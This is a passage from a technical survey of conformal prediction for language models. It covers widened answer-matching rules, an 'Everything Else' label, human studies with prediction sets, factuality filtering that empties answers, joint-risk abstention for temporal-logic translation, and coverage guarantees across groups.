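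*An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) uses a much weaker function. A language model translates reasoning problems into answer set programs, which are logic programs that a solver can run, and the function returns 1 if the solver can parse the program. The paper describes this check as an objective and reliable estimate of a sample's usefulness, preferable to counting the words that the sample shares with a reference text. A program must parse to be useful, but one that parses can still encode the wrong problem. The check doesn't use reference answers, so scrambling them would leave the success rate unchanged.

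The rule needs some loosening because exact matching rejects many right answers. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected over 23,000 human judgements of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Raters considered 55% of the answers that did not exactly match the reference to be equivalent to it. In one case the reference was "50–140 cm" and the system answered "0.5–1.4 m". If an exact-match program graded the 100 questions above, it might count 50 top answers as right instead of 60, and a better matching rule would restore the missing ten.

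Counting shared words is a poor remedy. The two measurements above score 0 because they have no word in common under the usual count. "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", although it is a different statement and the wrong answer. Bulian and colleagues instead ask whether the new answer could replace the reference without losing relevant information or adding anything misleading. An answer that adds a useful detail can replace a bare one, but the reverse isn't always true. They trained a small model to predict the raters' verdicts. Calibrating with better matching made the prediction sets up to 2.6 times smaller.

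### A label for everything else

Neither larger sets nor a better matching rule can help when no acceptable answer is among the samples. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, therefore let the set include a label called "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers that the model has not produced. They count a set with this label as a success, whatever the right answer is. Coverage is then

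coverage = share of sets with the label + share of sets without it that contain the right answer.

The second share can't exceed the support rate, π, so at least 1−α−π of the sets need the label. With 80% support and a 95% target, that is 15%. A system could reach 100% coverage by adding the label to every set, but the label would then be uninformative. The difficulty is adding it only where an answer is probably missing.

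This requires an estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the right answer is not among the samples. Noorani and colleagues use a classic estimator known as Good–Turing. If N₁ distinct answers have appeared exactly once among t samples, the estimate is

missing mass ≈ N₁/t.

When many answers have appeared only once, others of similar probability have probably not appeared at all. Suppose ten samples give Antwerp five times, Madrid three times, and Brussels and Amsterdam once each. Two answers appeared only once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%.

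To limit the label's use, the method scores each sampled answer at 1 minus its estimated probability and the label at 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Sampled answers therefore score between 0 and 1 and the label between 1 and 2, so as the threshold rises, the label enters a set only after all the sampled answers have. It enters first for the questions with the highest estimated missing mass. When a calibration question has no correct sample, the reference answer gets the label's score. If the fraction of such questions is below α, the threshold normally stays at or below 1 and the label hardly ever appears.

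The method also draws more samples for questions that benefit more from them. If N₂ answers have appeared exactly twice in t samples, one more sample should reduce the missing mass by about 2N₂/t². The system stops sampling when this reduction falls below a cut-off, which the engineer sets to keep the average number of samples per question within a chosen limit.

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with that of Quach and colleagues and with SCOPE-Gen, from the 2024 paper on sequential filtering. Neither older method has such a label, so Noorani and colleagues added it to both. They also gave their own method the same average number of samples as the others. The tests used LLaMA-3 8B and Mixtral-8x7B, with exact matching. The last column is the measured coverage minus the share of sets with the label.

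| Task and target | Method | Measured coverage | Sets with the label | Right answer in a set without the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics, 95% | Noorani and colleagues | 95% | 16% | 79% |
| | Quach and colleagues | 93% | 70% | 23% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% | 32% |
| Recognising shapes, 60% | Noorani and colleagues | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| | Quach and colleagues | 58% | 40% | 18% |
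| | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% | 30% |
| Working out dates, 70% | Noorani and colleagues | 71% | 25% | 46% |
| | Quach and colleagues | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% | 27% |

In the mathematics test, the three methods have almost the same coverage, but one gives a usable set for 79% of questions and another for 23%. Reporting coverage alone would hide this difference, as it would for the similar label in Azizi's experiments.

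The estimate can miss errors because it measures how likely the model is to produce something new, not how likely it is to be wrong. In Azizi's museum example, every sample was Antwerp or Madrid, both wrong, and neither appeared exactly once. The estimated missing mass is therefore zero, and the label would be included only as a last resort, even though the set needs it. Average coverage still holds because calibration questions of this kind get a score of 2. But if they make up more than a fraction α of the calibration questions, the threshold rises to 2 and the label enters every set.

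Noorani and colleagues also report that their system removes sampled answers from sets that contain the label, because they say these answers add no further benefit. That is true for coverage, but a user who can recognise a right answer loses the chance to find one among those removed. The label's definition would also have to change, because it currently covers only answers that the model never produced. If the system removes a right answer that the model did produce, the set no longer covers it.

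### What people do with a set

The best argument for larger sets is that someone can choose from them. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a randomised trial with preregistered main comparisons. They assigned 450 paid participants to one of three tasks and gave them no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set, with 50 people in each combination. The tasks were naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and choosing the type of a name in a Wikipedia sentence. Both kinds of set came with the same stated coverage.

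The table gives the effects on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Conformal set against no help | Top three against no help | Conformal set against top three | Coverage of the conformal sets | Accuracy of the model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
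| Objects | 0.8 | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.5 | 94.1% | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 91.8% | 67.2% |
| Types of names | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Conformal sets clearly helped people, and helped more than a fixed list of three answers. They are smaller on average, and people can see that the model is sure when a set has only one answer. But people with a conformal set did better than the model's top answer only on the photographs. On the emotion task, the sets contained the right answer 91.8% of the time and participants picked from the set about 92% of the time, yet participants were right only 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the model's top answer.

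When Cresswell and colleagues enlarged the emotion sets from 2.49 to 2.77 answers on average, accuracy fell to 56.9%, a drop small enough to be chance. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) provides better evidence on set size, with 194,407 choices from 2,751 people. The study paired the same noisy photographs with every set its method could produce, so the pictures did not differ between small and large sets. When the set contained the right label, people were right more often with smaller sets, except on easy pictures.

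Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label pictures, choosing among 1,000 labels, in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. On hard but undistorted pictures, participants were right 74.2% of the time with prediction sets of about 8 labels and 52.8% with sets of about 51. Coverage was 90% in both groups. The pictures also differed, so set size may not explain the whole gap. But when people with a set answered wrongly on undistorted pictures, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

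The sets were more useful on some pictures that Zhang and colleagues had distorted with blur, snow or frost. On hard pictures where the sets had about 30 labels, people's accuracy was 45.1% with the sets and 23.6% without them. Where the sets had about 91 labels, accuracy was 51.1%, no better than the 52.2% of people who worked alone. A long list can therefore help someone who has little idea what the picture shows, but a list that includes the right answer doesn't always help.

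One way to get more from a prediction set is to forbid answers outside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could also pick "Other". But if the set doesn't contain the right answer, an error is certain. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) defines harm as the restriction causing an error by someone who would have been right alone, and reports a trade-off between avoiding such cases and raising average accuracy. In the experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), sets mostly helped people but improved accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others, and making coverage equal across the groups increased the difference.

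### When widening is a correction

Widening corrects an over-strict rule if the recipient can act as well on the newly admitted outputs as on the ones that already counted. Otherwise it only replaces the goal with an easier one. For example, almost any reader who wanted "50–140 cm" can act as well on "0.5–1.4 m". Fisch and colleagues suggest building this test into the admission function, so that a new piece of evidence counts if the person or model checking the claim reaches nearly the same verdict with it as with the reference evidence.

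Whether widening the acceptance rule corrects it depends on what the output is used for. Suppose the old rule required the database entry for Charlotte Reed, and an engineer now accepts any person named Charlotte. This is a correction for a type classifier that only has to output "person", but not for an assistant who has to email the agenda to the chair of the meeting. If the linking program instead passes on both Charlotte Reed and Charlotte, North Carolina, a later component that reads the sentence can choose between them, but the extra entry doesn't help a component that always takes the first one.

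*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme recipients, an expert who recognises the right answer whenever the set contains it and a guesser who picks from the set at random. The expert's accuracy equals coverage, so in the example of 100 questions the expert gets 72 right with the smaller sets and 80 with all the samples.

The guesser's result depends on the sizes of the sets. Suppose that under the second rule 60 sets have one answer and 40 have two, and that 48 and 24 of them, respectively, contain the right one. The guesser then gets 48 + 24/2 = 60 right on average, no more than from the top answers alone. If with all the samples 30 sets have one answer, 30 have two and 40 have four, and 27, 25 and 28 of them contain the right one, the guesser gets 27 + 25/2 + 28/4 = 46.5 right on average, although reported success has risen to 80.

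The last two rules add nothing to either recipient's score. The seven sets that pass because of a shared word contain only wrong answers. The eight that pass because of the label help someone who can look the answer up elsewhere, but that person would also search for answers to 12 questions that have the same label and already counted as successes.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the relationship between coverage guarantees and people's goals and strategies as murky. An engineer can measure it for a particular system by giving recipients the cases that only the wider rule accepts and counting how often they act correctly. Cresswell's trial offers rough evidence that replacing the top answer with a set mostly just made it easier for an output to count as correct on the emotion task, where participants did worse than the model alone,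 but helped on the photographs, where they did better.

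## Filtering claims and withholding outputs

Widening the acceptance rule makes more outputs count as correct. A system can also improve its scores by deleting doubtful claims from an answer or withholding the answer altogether. Fewer wrong statements then reach the user, but the system hasn't corrected any.

### Deleting claims

Suppose a language model answers a question about Charlotte Reed with three claims: that she sits on the budget committee, that she will chair Monday's meeting, and that she was born in North Carolina. The last claim is false. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to use conformal prediction to set a cutoff for deleting such claims.

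1. A language model splits each answer into small claims that someone could check one at a time.
2. A program gives each claim a score, which is high when the available evidence seems to back it.
3. For each of n calibration answers, a person or a model marks the unsupported claims, and the program records the highest score among them. If every claim has support, it records minus infinity.
4. The engineer sets the cutoff from the n recorded scores, as in split conformal prediction.
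5. For a new answer, the program deletes every claim that scores at or below the cutoff.

By the usual ranking argument, the highest-scoring unsupported claim in a new answer falls at or below the cutoff with probability at least 1−α. When it does, the program deletes every unsupported claim. The argument works because, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes, raising the cutoff can only remove claims.

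If the three claims about Reed score 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48, a cutoff of 0.50 removes only the false one. A cutoff of 0.58 also removes a true claim, and a cutoff of 0.70 removes all three. The method counts the empty answer as a success because it contains no unsupported claims.

### Where the successes come from

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied this filter to a system that searches Wikipedia up to three times and uses what it finds to write the next query. To score a claim, a program multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and keeps the highest product. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three collections. With a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0%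 of the unfiltered ones. But the filter kept only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims and left 48.6% to 90.3% of the answers empty.

In a simpler test with Llama and a single search, 20.97% of the filtered answers were non-empty, and 88.51% of those were fully supported. The success rate is then

79.03% + 20.97% × 88.51% = 79.03% + 18.56% = 97.6%.

Rehman and Yeh report a success rate of 96.27%, but empty answers contribute about 79 of these percentage points. This implies that non-empty, fully supported answers make up 17.24% of the total, or 82% of the non-empty answers. The 82% is lower than the 88.51% figure, probably because the latter is an average over 100 random splits of the questions, in which a split with one non-empty answer counts as much as one with ten. Before filtering, 61.67% of the questions had a fully supported answer.

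The high success rate was also almost inevitable. Each split had 30 calibration answers and 30 test answers. At a 95% target, the split conformal formula gives position ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the cutoff is the highest of the 30 calibration scores, and a single answer determines it. Because the splits are random, a test answer has a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding all 30 scores, whatever the model or the questions, and even if the claim scores are random. The expected success rate is therefore 30/31, or 96.8%, and all seven measured rates are within a point of it.

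The answers that still have content are more informative. The table shows them for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

| Target | Natural Questions: non-empty | Fully supported among these | TriviaQA: non-empty | Fully supported among these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
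| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

A stricter filter left better answers on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, it left far fewer answers of about the same quality, and recalculating from the overall success rate lowers the 71.7% to 63%. The claim score may be the cause, since it measures whether a passage and a claim are about the same thing. A passage that gives Reed's birthplace as Ohio is very similar to the claim that she was born in North Carolina, even though it contradicts that claim.

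A newer model didn't remove the trade-off. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), Rehman and Yeh used GPT-6 Luna, which decided after each search whether to search again. On Natural Questions, 65.3% of its unfiltered answers were fully supported. After filtering with a 95% target, only 17.2% of its answers had any content left, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. The filter therefore deleted an entire, fully supported answer for at least 48 of every 100 questions. In both studies, the model that wrote the answers also judged which claims had support, so its own errors may have affected the labels.

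### Measures that penalise empty answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, propose measures that an empty answer can't satisfy. They assume perfect retrieval, so the model always receives a text sufficient to answer the question. This assumption excludes the limit that poor retrieval places on a system's answers, and it makes an empty answer a clear failure. In a real system, an empty answer can be right when the search has found nothing.

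| Measure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Non-empty rate | Answers that keep at least one claim |
| Non-vacuous factuality | Non-empty answers in which every claim is true |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information to settle the question |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among answers that were sufficient before filtering |

The last measure separates the filter's failures from the model's. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are sufficient before filtering, and 48 of those remain sufficient afterwards. Sufficient correctness is then 48%, and the conditional figure is 60% (48 of 80). The model gave insufficient answers to 20 questions, and the filter made another 32 answers insufficient.

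Chen and colleagues tested the filter on short biographies, competition mathematics and Natural Questions. At high targets, it removed many true claims with every scoring method they tried. Larger scoring models didn't reliably help, and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. On the biographies, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat the language models that rated claims, but on mathematics the language models kept more true claims. Giving the answering model the reference text improved the answers themselves. With that text, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote biographies of little-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

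They then tested calibration data that didn't match the test data. In one test, they set the cutoff with 50 human-labelled examples of GPT-4's output and applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of answers with only true claims often fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics and at high targets. With Qwen3-4B, filtering by some scores based on textual support still met the target, but it removed many true claims, and it didn't consistently meet the target with two other models. Calibrating on 50 examples from the model in use largely avoided the problem.

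Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with distractors, which are plausible false claims, and left the calibration answers unchanged. GPT-5-nano wrote the distractors and kept only those it judged it might have produced itself. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of distractors grew. Setting a very high target could bring the rate back up, but this also filtered out most of the true claims.

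An engineer who expects such errors might add distractors to the calibration answers too. When 25% of the claims in the test answers were distractors, 10% in the calibration answers was too few to reach the target, and 25% was enough. But filtering then left many more answers empty, especially in mathematics. An answer fails if even one false claim survives, so the cutoff depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration answer, and convincing false claims push it above many true ones. The engineer also has to guess the share of distractors in advance.

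All of these results depend on GPT-5-nano's labels. On a sample of 200 claims, its labels matched those of two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students' labels matched each other 73.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model labels claims as well as a person does. But a 95% target means less when two people disagree about more than a quarter of the labels.

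### Accepting or withholding a whole output

A robot that needs one complete instruction can't use a partial answer or a set of candidates. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) study systems that translate instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time. In one example, the instruction means that whenever A happens, B must hold from 3 to 12 time units later. The translation instead requires B to hold whenever A does, but only between 3 and 12 time units from the start. The formula is valid and the robot could carry it out, but the robot would do the wrong thing.

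Their system gives each translation a score that averages two signals and is higher when the translation looks more suspicious. For the first signal, GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well the result matches the original instruction. For the second, the system translates the instruction five times and measures what share of the formulas fall outside the largest group with the same meaning. If the score is at or below a threshold, the system accepts the formula. Otherwise it abstains, withholding the formula.

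The threshold limits the joint risk, the probability, over all inputs, that an output is both accepted and wrong. Withheld outputs add nothing to this risk. A stricter threshold cannot raise it, so the engineer can set the threshold by conformal risk control. For example, with 200 calibration outputs and a risk limit of α = 0.05, the threshold may accept at most nine wrong outputs, because (9 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just below 0.05.

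Wang and colleagues compare this with a threshold calibrated for coverage on the same scores. Their results fit a rule that accepts a share 1−α of the correct translations. This rule puts no limit on wrong translations that score as well as the correct ones. If the rule instead accepted 95% of all translations, the joint risk in a group with 30.9% errors would be at least 25.9%, but they measured 6.6%.

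The tests covered three logic languages, each with three groups of instructions of increasing complexity. GPT-5.2, with twenty examples in its prompt, translated the instructions into STL and LTL. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained for the task translated them into SpaTiaL. The table shows six of the nine groups at α = 0.05, which allows 7.5 wrong formulas per 150 instructions.

| Instructions | Translator's error rate | Wrong formulas accepted per 150, coverage | Wrong formulas accepted per 150, joint risk |
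| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STL, medium | 43.4% | 55.7 | 6.9 |
| STL, complex | 55.1% | 72.8 | 1.8 |
| LTL, simple | 64.9% | 91.2 | 0 (withholds everything) |
| LTL, complex | 50.3% | 51.9 | 7.2 |
| SpaTiaL, medium | 14.9% | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| SpaTiaL, complex | 30.9% | 9.9 | 6.9 |

Coverage calibration accepted up to 91 wrong formulas per 150, in a group where joint-risk calibration accepted no formulas. Joint-risk calibration accepted at most 7.3 wrong formulas per 150, in a different group. The two methods gave similar results with the more reliable SpaTiaL translator, because its errors were easier to distinguish from its correct formulas.

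The two methods also respond to α in opposite ways. When Wang and colleagues raised α from 0.05 to 0.30 on the simple LTL instructions, the joint risk under coverage calibration fell from 60.8% to 41.2%. A larger α lets the rule accept fewer correct translations, and it then accepts fewer wrong ones too. A cautious user who chose a smaller α would therefore get more wrong formulas.

Zwart (2026) makes a similar point in *Conformal Tradeoffs* about classifiers with two labels. Two of them can have the same 90% coverage but differ in how often they commit to a wrong label. One might always return a single label, which is wrong 10% of the time. The other might return only the right label for half of the inputs, both labels for 40% and no label for 10%, so it never commits to a wrong one. Zwart recommends freezing the thresholds and then counting commitments, deferrals and errors on separate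 labelled cases.

### How much a system can accept

The translator's error rate p and the risk limit α determine how many outputs a system can accept. A perfect score ranks every correct output ahead of every wrong one. The system can then accept all the correct outputs, which are a share 1−p of the total, and add wrong ones until they make up a share α. The most it can accept is

min(1, 1 − p + α).

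If the score is useless, the accepted outputs are a random sample with the same error rate, p, as all outputs. If the system accepts a fraction a of outputs, the joint risk is a × p. To keep this risk at or below α, the system can accept at most a fraction α/p of outputs, or all of them if p is below α.

For the complex SpaTiaL instructions, the error rate p is 0.309. At α = 0.10, a perfect score would let the system accept 79.1% of the formulas, and a useless score would let it accept 32.4%. The real system accepted about 77%, with a joint risk of 8.8%, so its score was close to perfect. The STL translator was wrong about 48% of the time, which lowers the limits to 62% for a perfect score and 21% for a useless one. The system accepted 34.7% of the STL formulas, which is closer to the limit for a useless score.

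Joint risk is easy to confuse with the error rate among accepted outputs, which matters more to someone looking at an accepted formula. For the complex SpaTiaL instructions that rate is 8.8/77, or 11.4%, which is above 10% even though the joint risk is below it. On the STL instructions it could be as high as 10/34.7, or 29%. With a useless score it would stay at p, so the accepted formulas would be no more reliable than before, and the system would meet its risk limit only by accepting fewer of them. (Papers on abstention often call the accepted share "coverage", as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does, which adds to the confusion.)

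Limiting the error rate among accepted outputs is a stronger demand. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that if p is above α, the system must then abstain on at least

(p − α)/(1 − α)

of the inputs. Even a perfect score can accept wrong outputs only until they make up a share α of everything accepted. The correct outputs, 1−p, then make up the remaining share 1−α, so the system accepts (1−p)/(1−α) in total and withholds the rest.

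| Score, with p = 0.309 and α = 0.10 | Can accept if joint risk is limited | Can accept if the error rate among accepted outputs is limited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| Useless | 32.4% | Nothing |

The choice therefore matters little when the score is good but a great deal when it is poor. An operator who wants to cap a robot's total mistakes per day can use joint risk. A doctor who has to act on each accepted answer needs the error rate among accepted answers, which is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that ordinary acceptance thresholds generally don't guarantee control of this rate.

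### Errors that repeat

Scores are often poor because many wrong outputs look as good as correct ones. On the STL instructions, when the five translations of an instruction didn't all agree, 77.8% were wrong, compared with 37.5% when they did. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness if the samples share a cause of error. In the news pipeline, the linking program could return Charlotte, North Carolina, five times in a row because each run starts from the same wrong tag.

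Researchers have found such consistent errors in many settings. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Newer models are far more accurate on such questions, but an exploratory check with Claude models found the same kind of overconfidence. The two smaller Claude models also picked the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain, so a second opinion from another company's model isn't fully independent.

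Models that reason before answering make fewer errors, but their wrong answers are more often the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it. This chance rose in all ten comparisons across five collections of problems. Reasoning also cut, by an average factor of 2.7, the share of problems on which most answers were wrong. Disagreement between answers is therefore a weaker warning of error when a model reasons, although there are fewer errors to catch.

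Signals from inside the model can help a little in telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that two models gave a probability of at least 95%. For these answers, agreement among ten samples was barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 52% and 54% for the two models. The spread of the probabilities in the model's final layer did better, with AUROCs of 73% and 69%.

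Back-translation plays a similar role for Wang and colleagues, because it compares the formula with the instruction rather than with other formulas. But its AUROC was only 60% among translations on which all samples agreed. Some errors can't be caught by any such check, because the benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, and the instruction alone doesn't settle which formula is right.

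### When the system withholds everything

Consistent errors can also make a risk limit impossible to meet. When all five samples agree, the agreement score is zero, so the system has to accept all such translations or none of them. In the pooled STL calibration set of 600 translations, this group contained 161 wrong ones. In general, if the group with the lowest score contains L₀ wrong translations, the smallest risk limit under which the system can accept anything is

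(L₀ + 1)/(n + 1).

The floor for agreement alone is 162/601, or 27%, so a system that uses only agreement abstains on every input at α = 0.10. The back-translation score takes many more values, which lowers the floor to 5.8%, and averaging the two scores lowers it to 4.8%. Agreement and back-translation had almost the same AUROC on these instructions (66% and 63%), but at α = 0.10 agreement accepted none of them and back-translation accepted 28%.

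For the simple LTL instructions, the floor was 18.4% even with the combined score, which corresponds to 36 wrong translations among the lowest-scoring group in a calibration set of 200. The system therefore withheld everything at α = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Almost all the errors came from confusing logical operators or their order, which is hard to notice in a very short formula. Withholding everything has a joint risk of zero, so it satisfies the guarantee trivially, as an answer without claims does, but the engineer at least learns of the problem before anyone uses the system.

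Wang and colleagues suggest a larger calibration set or a higher α as remedies. More data only reduces the effect of the 1 in the numerator. If 36 of 200 translations are wrong and share the lowest score, about 360 of 2,000 will be too, and the floor will barely move. A better translator or a score that separates these translations would lower the floor.

### Screening the inputs

The joint-risk guarantee assumes that new instructions resemble the calibration ones. Wang and colleagues therefore add a screen that checks each instruction before translation. It uses numerical representations of meaning to measure how far the instruction is from its nearest neighbours in a reference collection, then compares this distance with the distances for a set of ordinary instructions. The screen rejects at most 5% of ordinary instructions on average, but it isn't guaranteed to catch unusual ones.

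They tested the screen on six pairings of STL instruction groups, calibrating on one group and running the system on the other, with α = 0.10. Without the screen, joint risk exceeded 10% in four pairings and reached 15.1%. With the screen, it exceeded 10% only in the pairing that had reached 15.1%, where a system calibrated on complex instructions received medium ones. The screen made no difference there because medium instructions didn't look unusual next to complex ones.

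These results are hard to interpret because joint risk was also too high in two of the three control runs, where the calibration and test instructions came from the same group. It was 12.5% for the medium group and 13.7% for the complex group, compared with 9.7% and 9.4% in the main experiment at the same α. Something other than the change of instructions must also have raised the risk.

The screen also rejected correct translations. On simple instructions, it cut joint risk from 10.9% to 2.6%, but the system then abstained on 32% or 40% of them, depending on the calibration group. The higher abstention rate did not reduce risk further, because the extra rejections were all correct translations. In the four pairings where the screen rejected a substantial number of instructions whose translations the threshold would have accepted, between 39% and 72% of those translations were wrong, and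 the robot could have used the rest.

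## What an average guarantee hides and how it breaks

A 90% guarantee can still hold despite a serious upstream failure if the calibration data contained that failure, but it can break if the data did not. Suppose a name finder fails on headlines in capital letters, so the final sets for headlines never include the right answer. If headlines are 8% of the inputs and the sets for all other inputs always include the right answer, overall coverage is 92%, so the guarantee holds even though coverage on headlines is zero. If the news agency later changes its feed and headlines become 30% of the inputs, coverage falls to 70% while the system still displays 90%.

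### Failures inside the error budget

How much an average can hide depends on the size of the affected group. Let w be the group's share of all inputs and c the coverage within it. Coverage on the other inputs is at most 100%, so a system that meets its target satisfies

w × c + (1 − w) ≥ 1 − α, and therefore c ≥ 1 − α/w.

At α = 0.1, coverage can't fall below 80% in a group that makes up half of the inputs, or below 60% in one that makes up a quarter. It can be zero in a group that makes up a tenth or less. *SAGE-CP* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) proves that the overall guarantee implies no tighter limits.

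Akhtar and Tanveer also measured how low coverage gets in practice, using a system with up to four models that classify an image by comparing it with written labels. The system runs one model first. If that model's two highest probabilities are close together, the system runs another model and averages the results, and so on, so difficult images take a longer route than easy ones. Akhtar and Tanveer calibrated the system for 90% coverage on ten image collections, first with one threshold for all images and then with a separate threshold for each route.

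| Images | Overall coverage, one threshold | Weaker route, one threshold | Weaker route, separate thresholds | Labels per set, one threshold | Labels per set, separate thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford Pets | 89.9% | 30.6% | 88.1% | 0.910 | 0.979 |
| Food-101 | 90.0% | 31.5% | 89.0% | 0.916 | 1.089 |
| Flowers-102 | 90.1% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 1.044 | 2.623 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 89.8% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 3.093 | 3.098 |
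| Mean of all ten | 90.0% | 62.3% | 88.7% | 1.893 | 2.212 |

The Oxford Pets figures imply that about 13% of the images took the longer route. For a group of that size, the formula allows coverage as low as about 24%, so the measured coverage of 30.6% is close to the worst case. Coverage on the easy images was about 99%, which kept the average at 90%.

To set separate thresholds, an engineer freezes the routing rule, sorts the calibration images by route and applies split conformal prediction to each group. The models and their probabilities stay the same. Overall coverage stays near 90%, so lower coverage on easy images offsets part of the improvement on difficult ones. On Oxford Pets, coverage on easy images fell to about 90%.

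The rest comes from larger sets. On Flowers-102, about 18% of the images took the longer route. The threshold for the easy images fell, so their sets can't have grown. The whole increase in average set size, from 1.044 to 2.623 labels, must come from the difficult images, whose sets gained roughly nine labels each. The system's first choice for each flower did not change, though a botanist might find the longer lists useful.

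Separate thresholds protect only the groups the engineer chose. Akhtar and Tanveer tested this by forming two other groups from the first model's highest probability. These groups matched the routes on 95.5% of the images. Even so, coverage in the weaker of the new groups was 84.5% with thresholds set by route and 89.1% with thresholds set for the new groups.

To calibrate a group separately, the system also has to recognise it without knowing the right answer. An engineer can do this for headlines, because the capital letters are visible, but not for sentences that the name finder gets wrong. But a separate threshold would not help the headlines in the example. If the name finder's mistake has already removed the right answer from the candidates, no threshold can bring it back. In the image tests, by contrast, every label was a candidate, so a large enough set always contained the right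 one.

Splitting data into smaller groups requires more calibration data, because each group needs enough to set its own threshold. Akhtar and Tanveer also tried splitting images into four groups by the number of models used. In 27 of 50 runs, at least one group had fewer than nine calibration images, too few for a finite threshold at 90% coverage, so the system returned every label for each image in that group. These groups held only 0.06% of the test images, but someone whose data included many rare groups would receive many useless sets.

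### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Taken to its limit, grouping would give each input its own guarantee. Without assumptions about the data, the sets would then have to include even absurd answers with probability at least 1−α. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, express the cost as a set size. If there are L possible answers, then for any input that has no chance of recurring exactly, the average set must contain at least

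(1 − α) × L

answers. With 18 types and α = 0.1, that is 16.2 types, while the type classifier in Kotte's pipeline returned 1.083 on average. When the answer is a number with no upper or lower limit, the average interval must be infinitely long.

A weaker demand is coverage for every group above a minimum size, including groups nobody has thought of. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25. To keep the miss rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the patients, the doctor can lower the overall miss rate to α × δ. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most αδ/δ = α. For 95% coverage in every group with at least a tenth of the patients, overall coverage must be 99.5%,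 which takes at least 199 calibration cases and usually very wide intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no assumption-free method can do substantially better.

Useful guarantees are possible if the engineer names the groups in advance, and the groups may overlap. For a 23-year-old man, Barber and colleagues compute one threshold from patients under 25, another from men and a third from all patients, then use the highest. This works well if the family of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. If the family can split almost any collection of 2n + 2 patients in every possible way, where n is the number of available cases, the guarantee is no more useful than one that protects every group.

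*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the choice of groups to those that depend on the right answer as well as the input, such as "photographs of rare plants". Its bound on the deviation from the target is inversely proportional to the group's share of the cases, so the bound is ten times looser for a group with 1% of the cases than for one with 10%.

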